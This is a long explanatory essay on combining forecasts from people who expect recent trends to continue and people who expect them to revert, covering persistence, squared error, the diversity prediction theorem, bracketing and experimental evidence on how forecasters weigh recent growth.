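# Combining forecasters who disagree about whether trends continue

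## Two opposite rules for carrying a trend forward

Forecast pooling means combining several forecasts of the same quantity into one. A finance ministry might pool four growth projections, for example. Pooling tends to help when forecasters make different mistakes. One common reason their mistakes differ is that some expect a recent trend to continue while others expect it to return to normal.

Suppose a measure, such as the number of people using a new service, has doubled three times in the past year, compared with a long-run rate of one doubling a year. Two forecasters study the same record. One predicts three more doublings next year and the other predicts one. If the measure is 100 today, the first forecast is 800 and the second is 200, though neither forecaster has made an arithmetic error or overlooked a fact.

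The forecaster who predicts three doublings is using the *momentum rule*: forecast that the recent rate of change will continue. The one who predicts a single doubling is using the *reversion rule*: forecast that the rate of change will return to its long-run average. What they disagree about is the surplus. *Excess growth*, or G, is the recent growth rate minus the long-run growth rate, here 3 − 1 = 2 doublings a year. *Persistence*, or p, is the share of that excess which carries into the next period. So the expected outcome for next year is

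long-run growth + p × G = 1 + 2p doublings.

Forecasting growth amounts to guessing p, the share of the excess that carries over. If p is 1, all of it carries over and the forecast is three doublings, while if p is 0, none does and the forecast is one. A p of 0.3 gives 1.6 doublings, which puts the measure at about 303 at the end of the year. p can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Above 1 the trend speeds up, and below 0 growth drops under its usual rate. The formula gives only the expected average, and growth in any real year also depends on luck.

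The two forecasts differ by G, so the choice between the rules matters little when recent growth is close to the long-run rate. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) illustrates this with Denmark, where income per head in the 1910s was 3,891 in standardised 1990 dollars and had been growing at 1.9% a year. Carrying that rate forward for the 94 years from 1916 gives 23,212 for 2010, close to the actual figure of 23,513. But 1.9% is also about the average growth rate across countries, so a reversion forecaster would have predicted a similar figure.

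### Why count in doublings

On a log scale, equal multiples take up equal distances, so the step from 100 to 200 is as long as the step from 400 to 800. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line on this scale, and small changes in the natural logarithm are roughly percentage changes, as Duke University's *The logarithm transformation* explains. The number of doublings is the base-two logarithm of the multiple, so a rise from 100 to 800, a multiple of eight, is three doublings.

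The pooled answer depends on the scale used to average the forecasts. Halfway between 800 and 200 is 500 in raw units, but halfway between three doublings and one is two doublings, or 400. If the measure ends the year at 400, the momentum forecaster missed by 400 in raw units and the reversion forecaster by only 200, though each was off by a factor of two. Measuring error in doublings, which treats these misses as equal, seems fairer for a quantity that compounds. But raw units are better for some purposes. A hospital that thinks 800 and 200 patients equally likely should expect 500 on average and budget for that.

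People also reason better in doublings. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 Swiss university students, none of them from mathematics or the sciences, to estimate the spread of a disease from 974 cases over 30 days without a calculator. One group heard that cases grew by 9% a day and the other that they doubled every eight days, which is practically the same speed. The true figure was about 13,000. The median answer was 5,000 in the group with the daily rate and 15,000 in the group with the doubling time, and the share of students who guessed too low was 65% against 41%. Doublings are no cure. When the researchers sped the disease up to a doubling every three days, the truth was about a million cases, and the median student with the doubling time still guessed only 256,000. (The median with the daily rate was 15,000.)

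Each forecast is scored by its *squared error*, which is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, multiplied by itself. Lower is better. If the measure doubles 1.6 times next year, the momentum forecaster is off by 1.4 and scores 1.96, while the reversion forecaster is off by 0.6 and scores 0.36. Squaring penalises large misses heavily, so a miss of two doublings scores four times as much as a miss of one. Forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, gives the lowest expected score. If one doubling and three doublings are equally likely, forecasting either one scores 2 on average (0 half the time and 4 the other half), whereas forecasting two doublings always scores 1. This is why the best forecast is the expected outcome, 1 + 2p, even in a year when the measure is unlikely to land exactly there.

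### Three things that go by the name of mean reversion

Someone who says "this will revert to the mean" could mean any of three forecasts, which differ by a factor of four in the running example.

Under the reversion rule, growth returns to its usual rate and the measure keeps its past gains, so it goes from 100 to 200. Reversion of a level is a harsher forecast, in which the quantity itself returns to its usual value or its old path. An investor who expects a share price to fall because it has risen far ahead of the company's earnings is making this kind of forecast. In the example, the measure stood at 12.5 a year ago. On its long-run path it would be at 25 now and 50 next year, so a forecaster who expects it to rejoin that path within the year is predicting that it will halve. The remaining option is to forecast no change, which leaves the measure at 100. Forecasting textbooks call this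 the naive forecast. As the chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains, it is the best forecast available for a random walk, a series whose past steps don't help predict the next one.

| Forecast for next year | Doublings | Level, from 100 today | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 3 | 800 | 1 |
| Growth returns to its usual rate (reversion rule) | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| No change in the level | 0 | 100 | −0.5 |
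| Level returns to its old path | −1 | 50 | −1 |

Throughout what follows, reversion means growth returning to its usual rate.

The term "persistence" can mislead here, because meteorologists use it for the forecast that tomorrow will be the same as today. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines it that way. In the running example, that forecast corresponds to a p of −0.5, far from 1, because an unchanged level is very different from unchanged growth. Still, meteorologists reached a version of the present problem first. Their other naive method, "climatology", forecasts the long-run average for the place and season. According to Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists had worked out more than 30 years earlier when each method beats the other, and had shown that the best weighted mix of the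 two beats both. These results concern levels of temperature or rain, so their numbers don't transfer to growth rates.

### Neither rule is a mere bias

Whether to guess a high or low p depends on what caused the excess growth. Much of the excess will continue if its cause is still operating next year, but it will disappear if the cause was a lucky run or a one-off event.

House prices are a familiar example of momentum. In *Housing Dynamics*, Glaeser and Gyourko (2007) found that across 115 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2005, a $1 rise in real prices in one year was followed on average by a further rise of 71 cents the next. That is a p of roughly 0.7, since the slope of a regression of this year's growth on last year's is the share of any unusual growth that tends to carry over. The true figure may well be lower, because price indices smooth the underlying data, which can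 create some momentum, and Glaeser and Gyourko's own model of a rational housing market produced none at one year. An older study of four cities, Case and Shiller's *The Efficiency of the Market for Single-Family Homes*, estimated the following year's change at between a quarter and a half of the first. Even a quarter would make last year's growth useful for forecasting.

Pritchett and Summers illustrate reversion with a baseball player on a hot streak, whose batting average over his last 20 turns at bat is 50 points above normal. Fifty points is 0.050, or one extra hit in 20 turns. It takes little theory to forecast that his next 20 will be closer to his usual form. The example also shows growth reversion rather than level reversion. A batting average is a rate, so when it falls back to normal, the extra hit stays in his total.

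Pritchett and Summers are mainly concerned with national economies, where the choice of p makes a large difference. China's income per head grew at 9.74% a year from 2000 to 2010. If that rate continued for 20 more years, China's economy would grow from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. If growth fell at once to 2%, the historical average across countries, it would reach $13.9 trillion. Pritchett and Summers regressed each decade's growth on the previous decade's, for up to 142 countries, and found a coefficient of around 0.3, which fell to 0.2 or less when the decades were further apart. Their forecast for China, which also allows for the tendency of poorer countries at the time to grow faster, was 5.01% a year for the first decade and 3.28% for the second, which would bring the economy to about $21 trillion.

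They conclude from this that a forecaster who expects unusual growth to continue should have to give a reason, while one who expects it to slow needs none beyond the record: "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does." Their own results weaken this a little, because fast growth persisted more than slow growth. Averaged over 1980 to 2011, the coefficient was 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for slower ones. But even 0.44 is closer to full reversion than to full momentum. Professional forecasters seem to have expected past growth to persist more than the record supports. The International Monetary Fund's country forecasts for 2014 to 2018 carried forward about 0.48 of past differences in growth, while the historical record over a comparable span supported about 0.26.

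Evidence from companies is similar, but more complicated. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, found no persistence in long-term earnings growth beyond what chance would produce. For sales, *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) reports a coefficient of about 0.3 when a firm's growth is within one standard deviation of its average. The paper models very large jumps as temporary, so a rational forecaster should expect less of them to last. If that holds elsewhere, p shrinks as G grows, and the running example, with a year at three times the usual pace, might need a lower p than a milder boom, depending on how much the measure normally varies.

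The horizon matters at least as much as the subject. In Glaeser and Gyourko's data, a $1 rise in house prices over five years went with a 32-cent fall over the next five, so the momentum rule works in this market over one year but fails over five. *An extrapolative model of house price dynamics* (Glaeser and Nathanson, 2017) explains both results. In the model, buyers assume that past prices reflected only demand at the time, so they expect prices that have risen to keep rising. That belief pushes prices up for a while, and then they fall back.

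People's intuitive forecasts seem to fall between the two rules. When shown a rising series, people forecast a further rise, but a smaller one than the trend implies. This is called trend damping. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) gives three possible explanations. People may anchor on the last data point and adjust too little, they may drift towards the average of the trends they saw earlier in the experiment, or they may have adapted to how trends behave outside the laboratory. If they have adapted, damping looks like a mistake in the experiment but is a fairly sensible guess at p.

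### What has to be decided

Someone who has the two forecasts, three doublings and one, and cannot tell which p to expect must first decide whether to average them. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan show in *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* that the squared error of an average is never worse than the average of the separate squared errors. In their forecasting class, the mean of the students' answers beat 68% of the students on a single question and 92% over five. But the guarantee only compares averaging with picking a forecaster at random. If the measure doubles 3.5 times, the average forecast of two doublings has a squared error of 2.25, which is better than the 3.25 expected from picking at random but much worse than the momentum forecaster's 0.25. Averaging works best when the outcome falls between the forecasts, which forecasters call bracketing.

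Equal weights give two doublings, which is the right expectation only if p is 0.5. If persistence is 0.3, as in national growth, the expectation should be about 1.6 doublings. If persistence is close to Glaeser and Gyourko's one-year figure for house prices, the expectation should be about 2.4.

The last decision is how confident to be in the result. Two doublings is the best single forecast when one and three are equally likely, though it may never be the actual outcome. It is little help to a planner who needs to know the chance that the measure will more than quadruple. That planner has to combine the forecasters' probabilities and ranges as well as their central guesses. Forecasts of AI progress raise all of these problems at once, and enough of them have now reached their target dates to check the answers.

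## Finding out which rule each forecaster uses

In the running example, the two forecasters' rules are obvious from their answers, three doublings and one. Most real forecasts fall in between. Suppose a third forecaster predicts two doublings. She may expect half of the excess growth to carry over (p = 0.5). She may expect none of it to carry over but think the normal rate is two doublings a year. Or she may have no view on the trend but know that the service's main competitor is about to close.

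Forecasters who follow the same rule (a *camp*) tend to miss in the same direction in the same year, so ten forecasts near three doublings may be little more than one opinion repeated ten times. To sort a panel into camps, the coordinator (the person who will combine the forecasts) can ask the forecasters for their reasoning and measure how strongly their forecasts respond to recent growth, though neither method is reliable alone.

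### Forecasts first, then reasons

The coordinator should collect every forecast before the forecasters hear each other's. Otherwise, when two people agree, nobody can tell whether they follow the same rule or one influenced the other. Everyone also needs the same data, target date and unit. For example, if the current value is 100, a forecaster who averages forecasts of 200 and 800 in raw numbers gets 500, or 2.3 doublings, while averaging in doublings gives 2. The higher figure can look like a lean towards momentum.

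How confident forecasters seem about a trend also depends on how they are asked. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* describes an experiment in which traders at a large bank, and students, were underconfident when they judged trends by giving probabilities and overconfident when they gave ranges. So a panel in which some members give probabilities and others give ranges can seem to disagree when it doesn't.

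The next step is to ask for reasons, using questions that would separate the possible explanations for a forecast of two doublings. What rate of growth does the forecaster consider normal? What caused the recent growth above that rate, and will that cause still be there next year? What does the forecaster know that isn't in the series? Someone with a long answer to the last question may belong to neither camp.

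When explaining their reasons, forecasters can sincerely describe a rule they don't follow. A forecaster may believe that unusual growth fades and still give the latest figure too much weight. To detect this, the coordinator needs a record of past forecasts.

### Measuring the response to recent growth

For each past forecast by the same person, the coordinator writes down the growth rate that the forecaster had just seen and the growth rate that the forecaster then predicted. A straight line fitted through these pairs (a regression) has a slope, which is the amount by which the prediction rises when the latest growth is one doubling higher. The slope is the forecaster's own p. The formula for the expected outcome, long-run growth + p × G, rearranges to

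predicted growth = (1 − p) × long-run growth + p × latest growth.

The slope is 1 for a pure momentum forecaster and 0 for a pure reversion forecaster. The height of the line gives what the forecaster regards as normal growth, so the coordinator doesn't need to know that in advance.

Here is an invented record for one forecaster over five years, in doublings.

| Year | Growth just seen | Growth predicted for the next year |
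|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The averages of the two columns are 1.0 and 1.1. Multiplying each year's two distances from these averages together and adding up the products gives 0.20. Dividing that by the sum of the squared distances in the first column, 0.40, gives a slope of 0.5. Where latest growth is zero, the line's height is 1.1 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6. Dividing that by 1 − 0.5 gives the forecaster's idea of normal growth, 1.2 doublings a year.

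Five observations are too few to conclude that this forecaster is halfway between the camps, though the record looks that way. Without year 4 the slope is exactly 0, as it would be for a pure reversion forecaster, and without year 2 it is 0.71. The usual 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.6 to 1.6, so the record is compatible with either rule and with some more unusual ones.

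If this forecaster's predictions kept the same scatter, it would take about 60 of them to estimate the slope to within 0.2 either way, and few people have made 60 annual forecasts. If the growth rates were twice as spread out, about 15 forecasts would be enough. This is a reason to test forecasters on old or invented series, some growing fast and some hardly at all, instead of waiting for a real record to build up. With only a handful of forecasts and no test, the forecaster's stated reasons are probably better evidence of which rule they use than the slope is.

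A second difficulty is that the slope is a fair measure of the rule only if the forecaster works from the series alone. A forecaster who learns in a year of fast growth that a competitor has closed will seem to follow momentum that year, whatever she thinks about trends. Researchers who want a clean measure therefore create the series themselves.

### Most people lean on the latest figure

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, did this with 207 people recruited through Amazon's online labour market. Each person saw 40 past values of a series, then spent 40 rounds forecasting the next two values and was paid for accuracy. The series varied around zero, and each new value was a fixed share of the previous one plus random noise. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six shares between 0 and 1. If the values represent growth above or below normal,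 the fixed share is the true p, and the slope of people's forecasts on the latest value is the p they acted on.

| True p | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of people's forecasts | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

People noticed the difference between series, since their slopes rose with the true p. But they gave the latest value too much weight in every case except the last, and the excess was largest when the latest value had no predictive value. In the running example with a true p of 0.2, the expected outcome is 1.4 doublings, but a forecaster with a slope of 0.62 would predict 2.24.

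Most people seem to have made forecasts between pure momentum and pure reversion, but too close to momentum. A slope of 0.45 could also come from a nearly equal mix of pure momentum and pure reversion forecasters. That explanation is unlikely, because the results were very similar when the researchers measured each person's slope separately and took the median.

Knowing the form of the process didn't help people much. The researchers repeated the experiment with 204 electrical engineering and computer science students at MIT and told half of them the exact form of the process, but not the value of p. The two halves made almost identical errors. People did overreact less when something drew their attention away from the latest value, such as a red line at zero on the screen or having to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before they could forecast. A coordinator could similarly mark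 the long-run growth rate on the chart, provided that every forecaster gets the same chart.

Afrouzi and colleagues also found that the overreaction was stronger for more distant forecasts, which is odd if people simply misjudge p. Suppose growth is normally one doubling a year but was three this year. A forecaster who expects half of any excess to carry over each year should predict two doublings next year and 1.5 the year after. Even if a half is too high, her error should shrink with distance. The researchers' explanation is that people let the latest value change their idea of what is normal. It therefore helps to ask each forecaster about the year after next as well. One who predicts two doublings for both years has probably raised her estimate of normal growth, so p = 0.5 would misdescribe her.

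The same researchers found that stock analysts, who are professionals working from richer information, underreacted to news for most firms when forecasting quarterly sales. But the pattern across series still held: the less persistent a firm's sales growth, the more the analysts leaned towards overreaction.

### Steep trends and shallow ones

In Harvey and Reimers's trend-damping experiments, the same people expected steep trends to weaken and shallow trends to strengthen (anti-damping). Together these expectations are compatible with the account above, though the first alone seems to contradict it. Both fit a forecaster with some idea of a normal trend and a p between 0 and 1.

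In their second experiment, 299 British participants (243 after the researchers removed outliers) saw 50 points of a noisy straight line and marked where they expected the next eight to fall. The lines rose by between 0.6 and 6.2 pixels a step. One group saw the five shallower lines and the other saw the five steeper ones, so both groups saw two of the lines. The first group expected the shallowest lines to rise faster than they had, and the second expected the steepest to rise more slowly. For the two shared lines, the group that saw the steeper set made steeper forecasts. Where extra noise made a difference, it pushed forecasts further towards the average line of the set.

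Other questions in the same sitting can shift a forecaster's idea of normal. But damping still appeared, as did anti-damping to a lesser degree, in a third experiment in which more than 1,200 people each saw a single series. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people bring a sense of typical growth with them from outside the laboratory. A coordinator should ask the real question before the batch of test series, because a forecaster who has just seen twenty booms may answer it as if booms were normal.

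### Amateurs and professionals

The coordinator could sort people by occupation, assuming that amateurs expect trends to continue and professionals expect them to fade. There is some evidence for the assumption about amateurs. *Betting on Trends* (De Bondt, 1993) used nearly 38,000 forecasts of share prices and exchange rates and found that non-experts expected apparent trends to continue. Their central forecasts put them in the momentum camp, but they hedged by giving ranges of possible outcomes that were lopsided in the opposite direction, so the coordinator needs both the forecast and the range.

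For professionals the evidence is more mixed. In *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, Thesmar and Verner (2026) ran the regression on several surveys of expected stock market returns, using the past year's return as the latest observation and controlling for recent earnings. When the past year's return was 10 percentage points higher, stock analysts expected about 1.4 points less over the next year. Individual investors in one series expected about 0.5 points more, which fits the expected split between professionals and amateurs, but company finance chiefs also expected about 0.4 points more. Another survey of individuals and the Livingston survey of professional forecasters showed no response.

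These samples are also small, with one observation a year over periods ranging from 22 years for the analysts to 73 for Livingston. The strongest evidence that a professional forecaster expects reversion comes from Value Line, an independent research firm with 69 years of forecasts. Its expected four-year return fell after good years, and Thesmar and Verner found that its expectations helped predict actual returns.

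One model explains why the two camps in a market should move in opposite directions. Naive investors raise their forecast when last year's return was higher, and sophisticated investors know they do this. Every share needs an owner, so when naive investors want more shares after a good year, the price rises until sophisticated investors want fewer. The higher price lowers future returns. If half of investors are naive and add 0.2 points to their forecast for each point of past return, an extra 10 points last year adds two points to the naive forecast, but the higher price takes one point off both forecasts. The naive forecast therefore rises by one point and the sophisticated forecast falls by one.

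In this model, the reversion camp exists because of the momentum camp, and that depends on trading. When people forecast how many users a service will have, no price adjusts to their opinions, so there is no reason to expect the two camps to mirror each other.

### One person, both rules

Even if you carefully measure which rule a forecaster uses on one question, the result may not hold for a different question, because people's expectations after a run depend on how the series has behaved and what they think produced it.

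Bloomfield and Hales (2002), in *Predicting the next step of a random walk*, showed 38 Cornell MBA students short charts that moved up or down by the same amount at each step, and asked them to predict the next move. Although the students knew the series were random, they expected the last move to repeat when the chart had rarely changed direction and to reverse when it had often changed direction.

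Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, repeated the experiment with 81 undergraduates in Singapore. Each student named the price at which they would sell a bet that paid 100 points if the next move was up and nothing if it was down. Someone who thinks the odds are even should ask for 50. On charts with fewer than three changes of direction, the students' prices favoured a repeat of the last move by 4.9 points on average. On charts with more than four changes, they favoured a reversal by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The effect is real but varied between charts. Prices favoured a repeat by 15 points on the chart with no changes of direction. On three charts with a single change, they favoured a repeat by 11 points, a repeat by 1 point and a reversal by 7 points.

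The same students then forecast real share prices 30 days ahead from a year of daily prices. Bao and colleagues classed each student as a momentum or a reversal type by which way they leaned more than half of the time. In the coin-toss task, 25% were momentum types, compared with at least half in the share-price task (the published percentages for that task add up to 116%, so the exact figure is uncertain). A student's type in one task did not predict their type in the other (the correlation was −0.014). The researchers conclude that the rule depends more on the series than on the person.

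They may be right, but the test is weaker than it looks. Someone who answered all 16 coin-toss questions by tossing a coin would give exactly eight momentum answers, and so get no label, only about 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, they would get a meaningless label. In the study, 18.5% of students got no label. Labels this noisy would fail to match across tasks even if people did have steady tendencies. The result does show that a label from one short test is nearly useless for another kind of question.

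What people think causes a run also affects whether they expect it to continue. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one outcome in a game of chance makes the opposite outcome more likely, and the hot-hand belief is that a person on a winning run will keep winning. Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer found both in a 2004 roulette experiment. Participants expected the wheel to switch colour after a run but expected their own run of correct guesses to continue, although the two sequences were statistically alike. Bao and colleagues describe a similar split in a coin-toss experiment by Huber and co-authors. People who guessed for themselves bet on heads more often after a run of tails, while those who relied on supposed experts favoured those on a recent winning streak.

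*Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* offers an explanation based on mental models. A gambler thinks of a roulette wheel as random, while a sports fan thinks of a player as someone with goals and some control over the result. The same may well apply to growth. A forecaster who attributes a service's three doublings to a talented team will probably predict more doublings than one who attributes them to luck. This is why the question about causes belongs on the coordinator's list, and why two forecasters with identical slopes on test series can disagree about whether the real trend will continue.

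### Labels go out of date

People also change rules over time, and recent success seems to be the main reason. The best evidence comes from learning-to-forecast experiments, in which participants predict the price of an asset and the price itself depends on the average of their predictions. In some of these markets the price settles down, while in others with an identical setup it swings up and down for the whole session. Mikhail Anufriev and Cars Hommes explained this in a 2012 paper with a model in which people choose among four simple rules, including a cautious trend-following rule and a bold one, and gradually switch to whichever has forecast best lately. Small early differences make one rule forecast better, more people adopt it, and their predictions then move the price. The model reproduced every kind of price path seen in the experiments.

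Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to a record of forecasters switching rules comes from currency markets. Chartists forecast from patterns in past prices, and fundamentalists forecast from economic conditions. These groups correspond only loosely to the two camps, because a fundamentalist usually expects the level of the price to return to its proper value, which is a more extreme forecast than the reversion rule makes. In a 1990 article, Jeffrey Frankel and Kenneth Froot used a magazine's annual reviews of currency forecasting firms. Fundamentalists outnumbered chartists in 1978, but chartists outnumbered fundamentalists ten years later. These counts don't show whether firms changed their methods or new firms entered with different ones. Either way, a pool of the industry's forecasts would have shifted from mostly one camp to mostly the other.

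Whether switching improves a panel depends on why the rule succeeded. If the momentum rule worked last year because the cause of the growth is long-lasting, its success is evidence of a high p, and forecasters who adopt it are learning. If it worked by luck, the panel fills up with momentum forecasters after a boom, when G is large and the choice of rule matters most, though p is no higher than before. Switching can also make forecasters' errors more alike. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019) ran seven learning-to-forecast markets of 21 to 32 people, larger than usual, and saw large price bubbles in six. The errors didn't cancel out because the participants had converged on the same trend-following strategy.

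Labelling each forecast by the rule behind it is safer than labelling the forecaster. Every new round needs its own questions about causes and normal growth, and a record from several years ago deserves less trust than a recent one. A warning sign is that panel members moved towards the same rule after a year in which it worked well.

### Whether the camps should talk first

If the two camps meet before the coordinator combines their forecasts, the meeting can hide their disagreement without improving the average. Suppose one forecaster expects three doublings, another expects one, and they both settle on two. The average is still two, but the coordinator can no longer see from the forecasts that three and one were both real possibilities. If the momentum forecaster is more persuasive and they settle on 2.6, the average has moved although nobody learned anything new about growth.

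Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2011 how easily this happens. They asked 144 people factual questions and let some of them revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the others' answers or the average. The answers moved closer together, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. The true answer tended to be nearer the edge of the narrowed range, but the participants became more confident.

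In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola asked American partisans factual questions on which the two parties' supporters tend to err in different directions, and showed each person estimates only from peers in their own party. Both sides became more accurate and moved closer together. One plausible reason is that people who are far off tend to be less confident and so revise more, which moves the group towards the truth.

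Forecasters of a trend may lack that advantage. Some people know roughly what the unemployment rate is and know that their estimate is good, but nobody knows next year's growth in that way. A forecaster with the wrong p has no particular reason to feel unsure. Discussion between camps therefore seems more likely to turn out as it did in the Lorenz experiment, though neither study tested forecasts of trends.

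Long discussion may also change forecasts very little. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments), and half were worried experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk, a development outside the project.

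Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The researchers traced part of it to starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. This resembles the dispute between the two rules, because the sceptics gave more weight to the long-run record. It is one small study of an extreme question, and nobody can score the answers yet, so it gives evidence about how far people move but not about whether moving would have made them more accurate.

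The two camps can still usefully exchange facts. If one forecaster knows that a competitor is closing, the others should know it too. The coordinator can circulate such facts without names or forecasts attached, ask for a second forecast, and keep the first ones, since only those are suitable for sorting people into camps. If a forecaster changes her forecast but can't name the fact that led her to change it, the coordinator should pool her first one.

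## When opposite errors cancel and when they do not

Suppose the coordinator has sorted the panel into two camps and has one forecast from each. The momentum forecaster predicts three doublings and the reversion forecaster predicts one. The accuracy of their average, two doublings, depends on the outcome, which is still unknown. But the coordinator can calculate in advance how much averaging will improve on picking a forecaster at random.

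### The diversity prediction theorem

For any set of forecasts of the same quantity,

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity.

*Diversity* here means the average squared distance of the forecasts from their average. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, popularised this relation as the diversity prediction theorem. The proof takes only a few lines.

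Call a forecast s, the average of all the forecasts c, and the outcome θ. Each forecaster's error splits into two parts, s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ). Squaring gives

(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)².

Averaging each term over the forecasters turns the left side into the average squared error. On the right, (s − c)² becomes the diversity, and (c − θ)², the squared error of the average forecast, is unchanged because it is the same for everyone. The middle term disappears because differences from an average always add up to zero. Subtracting the diversity from both sides gives the theorem.

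Here it is for the running example, with two possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 2.4 doublings | Outcome 3.5 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of momentum (3) | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Squared error of reversion (1) | 1.96 | 6.25 |
| Average squared error | 1.16 | 3.25 |
| Diversity | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error of the average (2) | 0.16 | 2.25 |

The average beats both forecasters when the outcome is 2.4 doublings but not when it is 3.5. Diversity is 1 in both columns because its formula doesn't include the outcome. It measures how much averaging gains over picking a forecaster at random, but doesn't show whether averaging will beat the better forecaster.

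In slides titled *Leveraging Diversity*, Page applies the theorem to a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which visitors to a livestock fair guessed the weight of an ox. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the average guess was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, and the average guess by less than one pound. The average was accurate because the guesses centred on the true weight. If every guess had been 100 pounds higher, the diversity would still have been 2,955.4, but the average would have been off by about 100 pounds.

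### Bracketing

The term *bracketing*, for an outcome that falls between the forecasts, comes from Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. (Forecasts can also bracket a base rate, the probability one would give before seeing anything specific to the case, which matters for pooling probabilities.)

Bracketing, where the outcome falls between the two forecasts, is easiest to see with absolute errors instead of squared ones. With forecasts of 1 and 3 and an outcome of 2.4, the forecasters miss by 1.4 and 0.6, or 1.0 on average, while the average forecast misses by only 0.4. For any bracketed outcome, averaging reduces the error by the smaller of the two misses, here 0.6, so it helps very little if one forecaster is almost exactly right. Without bracketing, averaging doesn't reduce the error. At an outcome of 3.5, for example, the misses are 2.5 and 0.5, or 1.5 on average,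 and the average forecast also misses by 1.5.

Even when the outcome falls between the two forecasts, their average doesn't always beat both. If the momentum forecast is three doublings and the reversion forecast is one, their average of two is closer than the momentum forecast only if the outcome is below 2.5, and closer than the reversion forecast only if it is above 1.5. The average therefore beats both only when the outcome is in the middle half of the gap between them.

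Many people underrate averaging. Told that two forecasters each tend to miss by one doubling, they expect the average of the two to miss by one doubling as well. Larrick and Soll found this belief to be common whether people reasoned from summary figures, from individual estimates or about averaging in general. The belief is wrong only because outcomes sometimes fall between the two forecasts, which is called bracketing. If that never happened, the belief would be exactly right for absolute error. People seemed to sense this, since the misconception weakened as the bracketing rate rose and when the researchers made bracketing easier to see. A coordinator who has to defend an average to a sceptical client could plot past pairs of forecasts with their outcomes to show how often bracketing occurred.

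The case for averaging also depends on how much a miss of a given size matters. When the outcome falls outside the bracket, averaging beats picking a forecaster at random only because squared error penalizes large misses disproportionately. Suppose instead that a forecast is useful to a planner only if it lands within 0.6 doublings of the outcome, and the outcome is 3.5 doublings. Picking one of the two forecasters at random then gives an even chance of a useful forecast, whereas the average is certain to be useless.

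### What makes both camps miss on the same side

The formula for expected growth leaves out luck. Actual growth also includes a surprise, e, that neither camp could foresee:

outcome = long-run growth + pG + e.

This surprise is the *common shock*, so called because it moves every forecaster's error in the same direction. The momentum forecast is long-run growth + G and the reversion forecast is long-run growth alone. Subtracting the outcome from each gives their errors:

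momentum error = (1 − p)G − e

reversion error = −pG − e.

If G is 2, p is 0.3 and there is no shock, the momentum forecast is 1.4 doublings too high and the reversion forecast is 0.6 too low. A shock of +0.8 raises the outcome to 2.4 doublings, and the errors still have opposite signs. A shock of +1.9 raises it to 3.5, and both forecasts are too low. After a boom, the forecasts bracket the outcome whenever the shock lies between −pG and (1 − p)G, a range of width G.

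In any single year, the two errors differ by G, the gap between the forecasts, whatever the outcome. Any surprise moves both errors by the same amount, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are negatively correlated that year. They offset each other only if the outcome lands between the forecasts. If p is 0.5 and shocks follow a bell curve, the chance of that depends only on how large G is relative to the standard deviation of the shocks.

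| G compared with a typical shock | Chance that the forecasts bracket the outcome | Chance that the average beats both forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 20% | 10% |
| Equal | 38% | 20% |
| Twice as large | 68% | 38% |
| Four times as large | 95% | 68% |

These figures are the most favourable, because a p of 0.5 puts the expected outcome halfway between the forecasts. If p is 0 or 1, one camp is right about the trend and the shock is as likely to push the outcome outside the range between the forecasts as into it, so the chance that the outcome falls between them is at most 50%.

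A coordinator can estimate both quantities in the left-hand column, G from the record and the size of a typical shock from how far growth has strayed from past forecasts. A big disagreement is a good reason to average when the measure is steady, but a much weaker one when it is erratic. The table also assumes that shocks are no larger after a boom than at other times. If booms make growth less predictable, a large G helps less than it seems to.

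### The record over many years

Covariance is the usual measure of whether the camps' errors tend to have opposite signs over many years. It is the average product of the two errors when each error averages zero. A positive covariance means the camps tend to miss on the same side.

Assume that booms and slumps balance, so that G averages zero, and that shocks average zero and have nothing to do with G or p. Assume also that p is no higher in booms than in slumps, or in big swings than in small ones. Multiplying the two errors gives

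−p(1 − p)G² + (2p − 1)Ge + e².

The middle term averages zero, which leaves

covariance = var(e) − E[p(1 − p)] × var(G),

where var is the variance and E the average over years. The covariance is negative only when the disagreement about persistence outweighs the common shocks.

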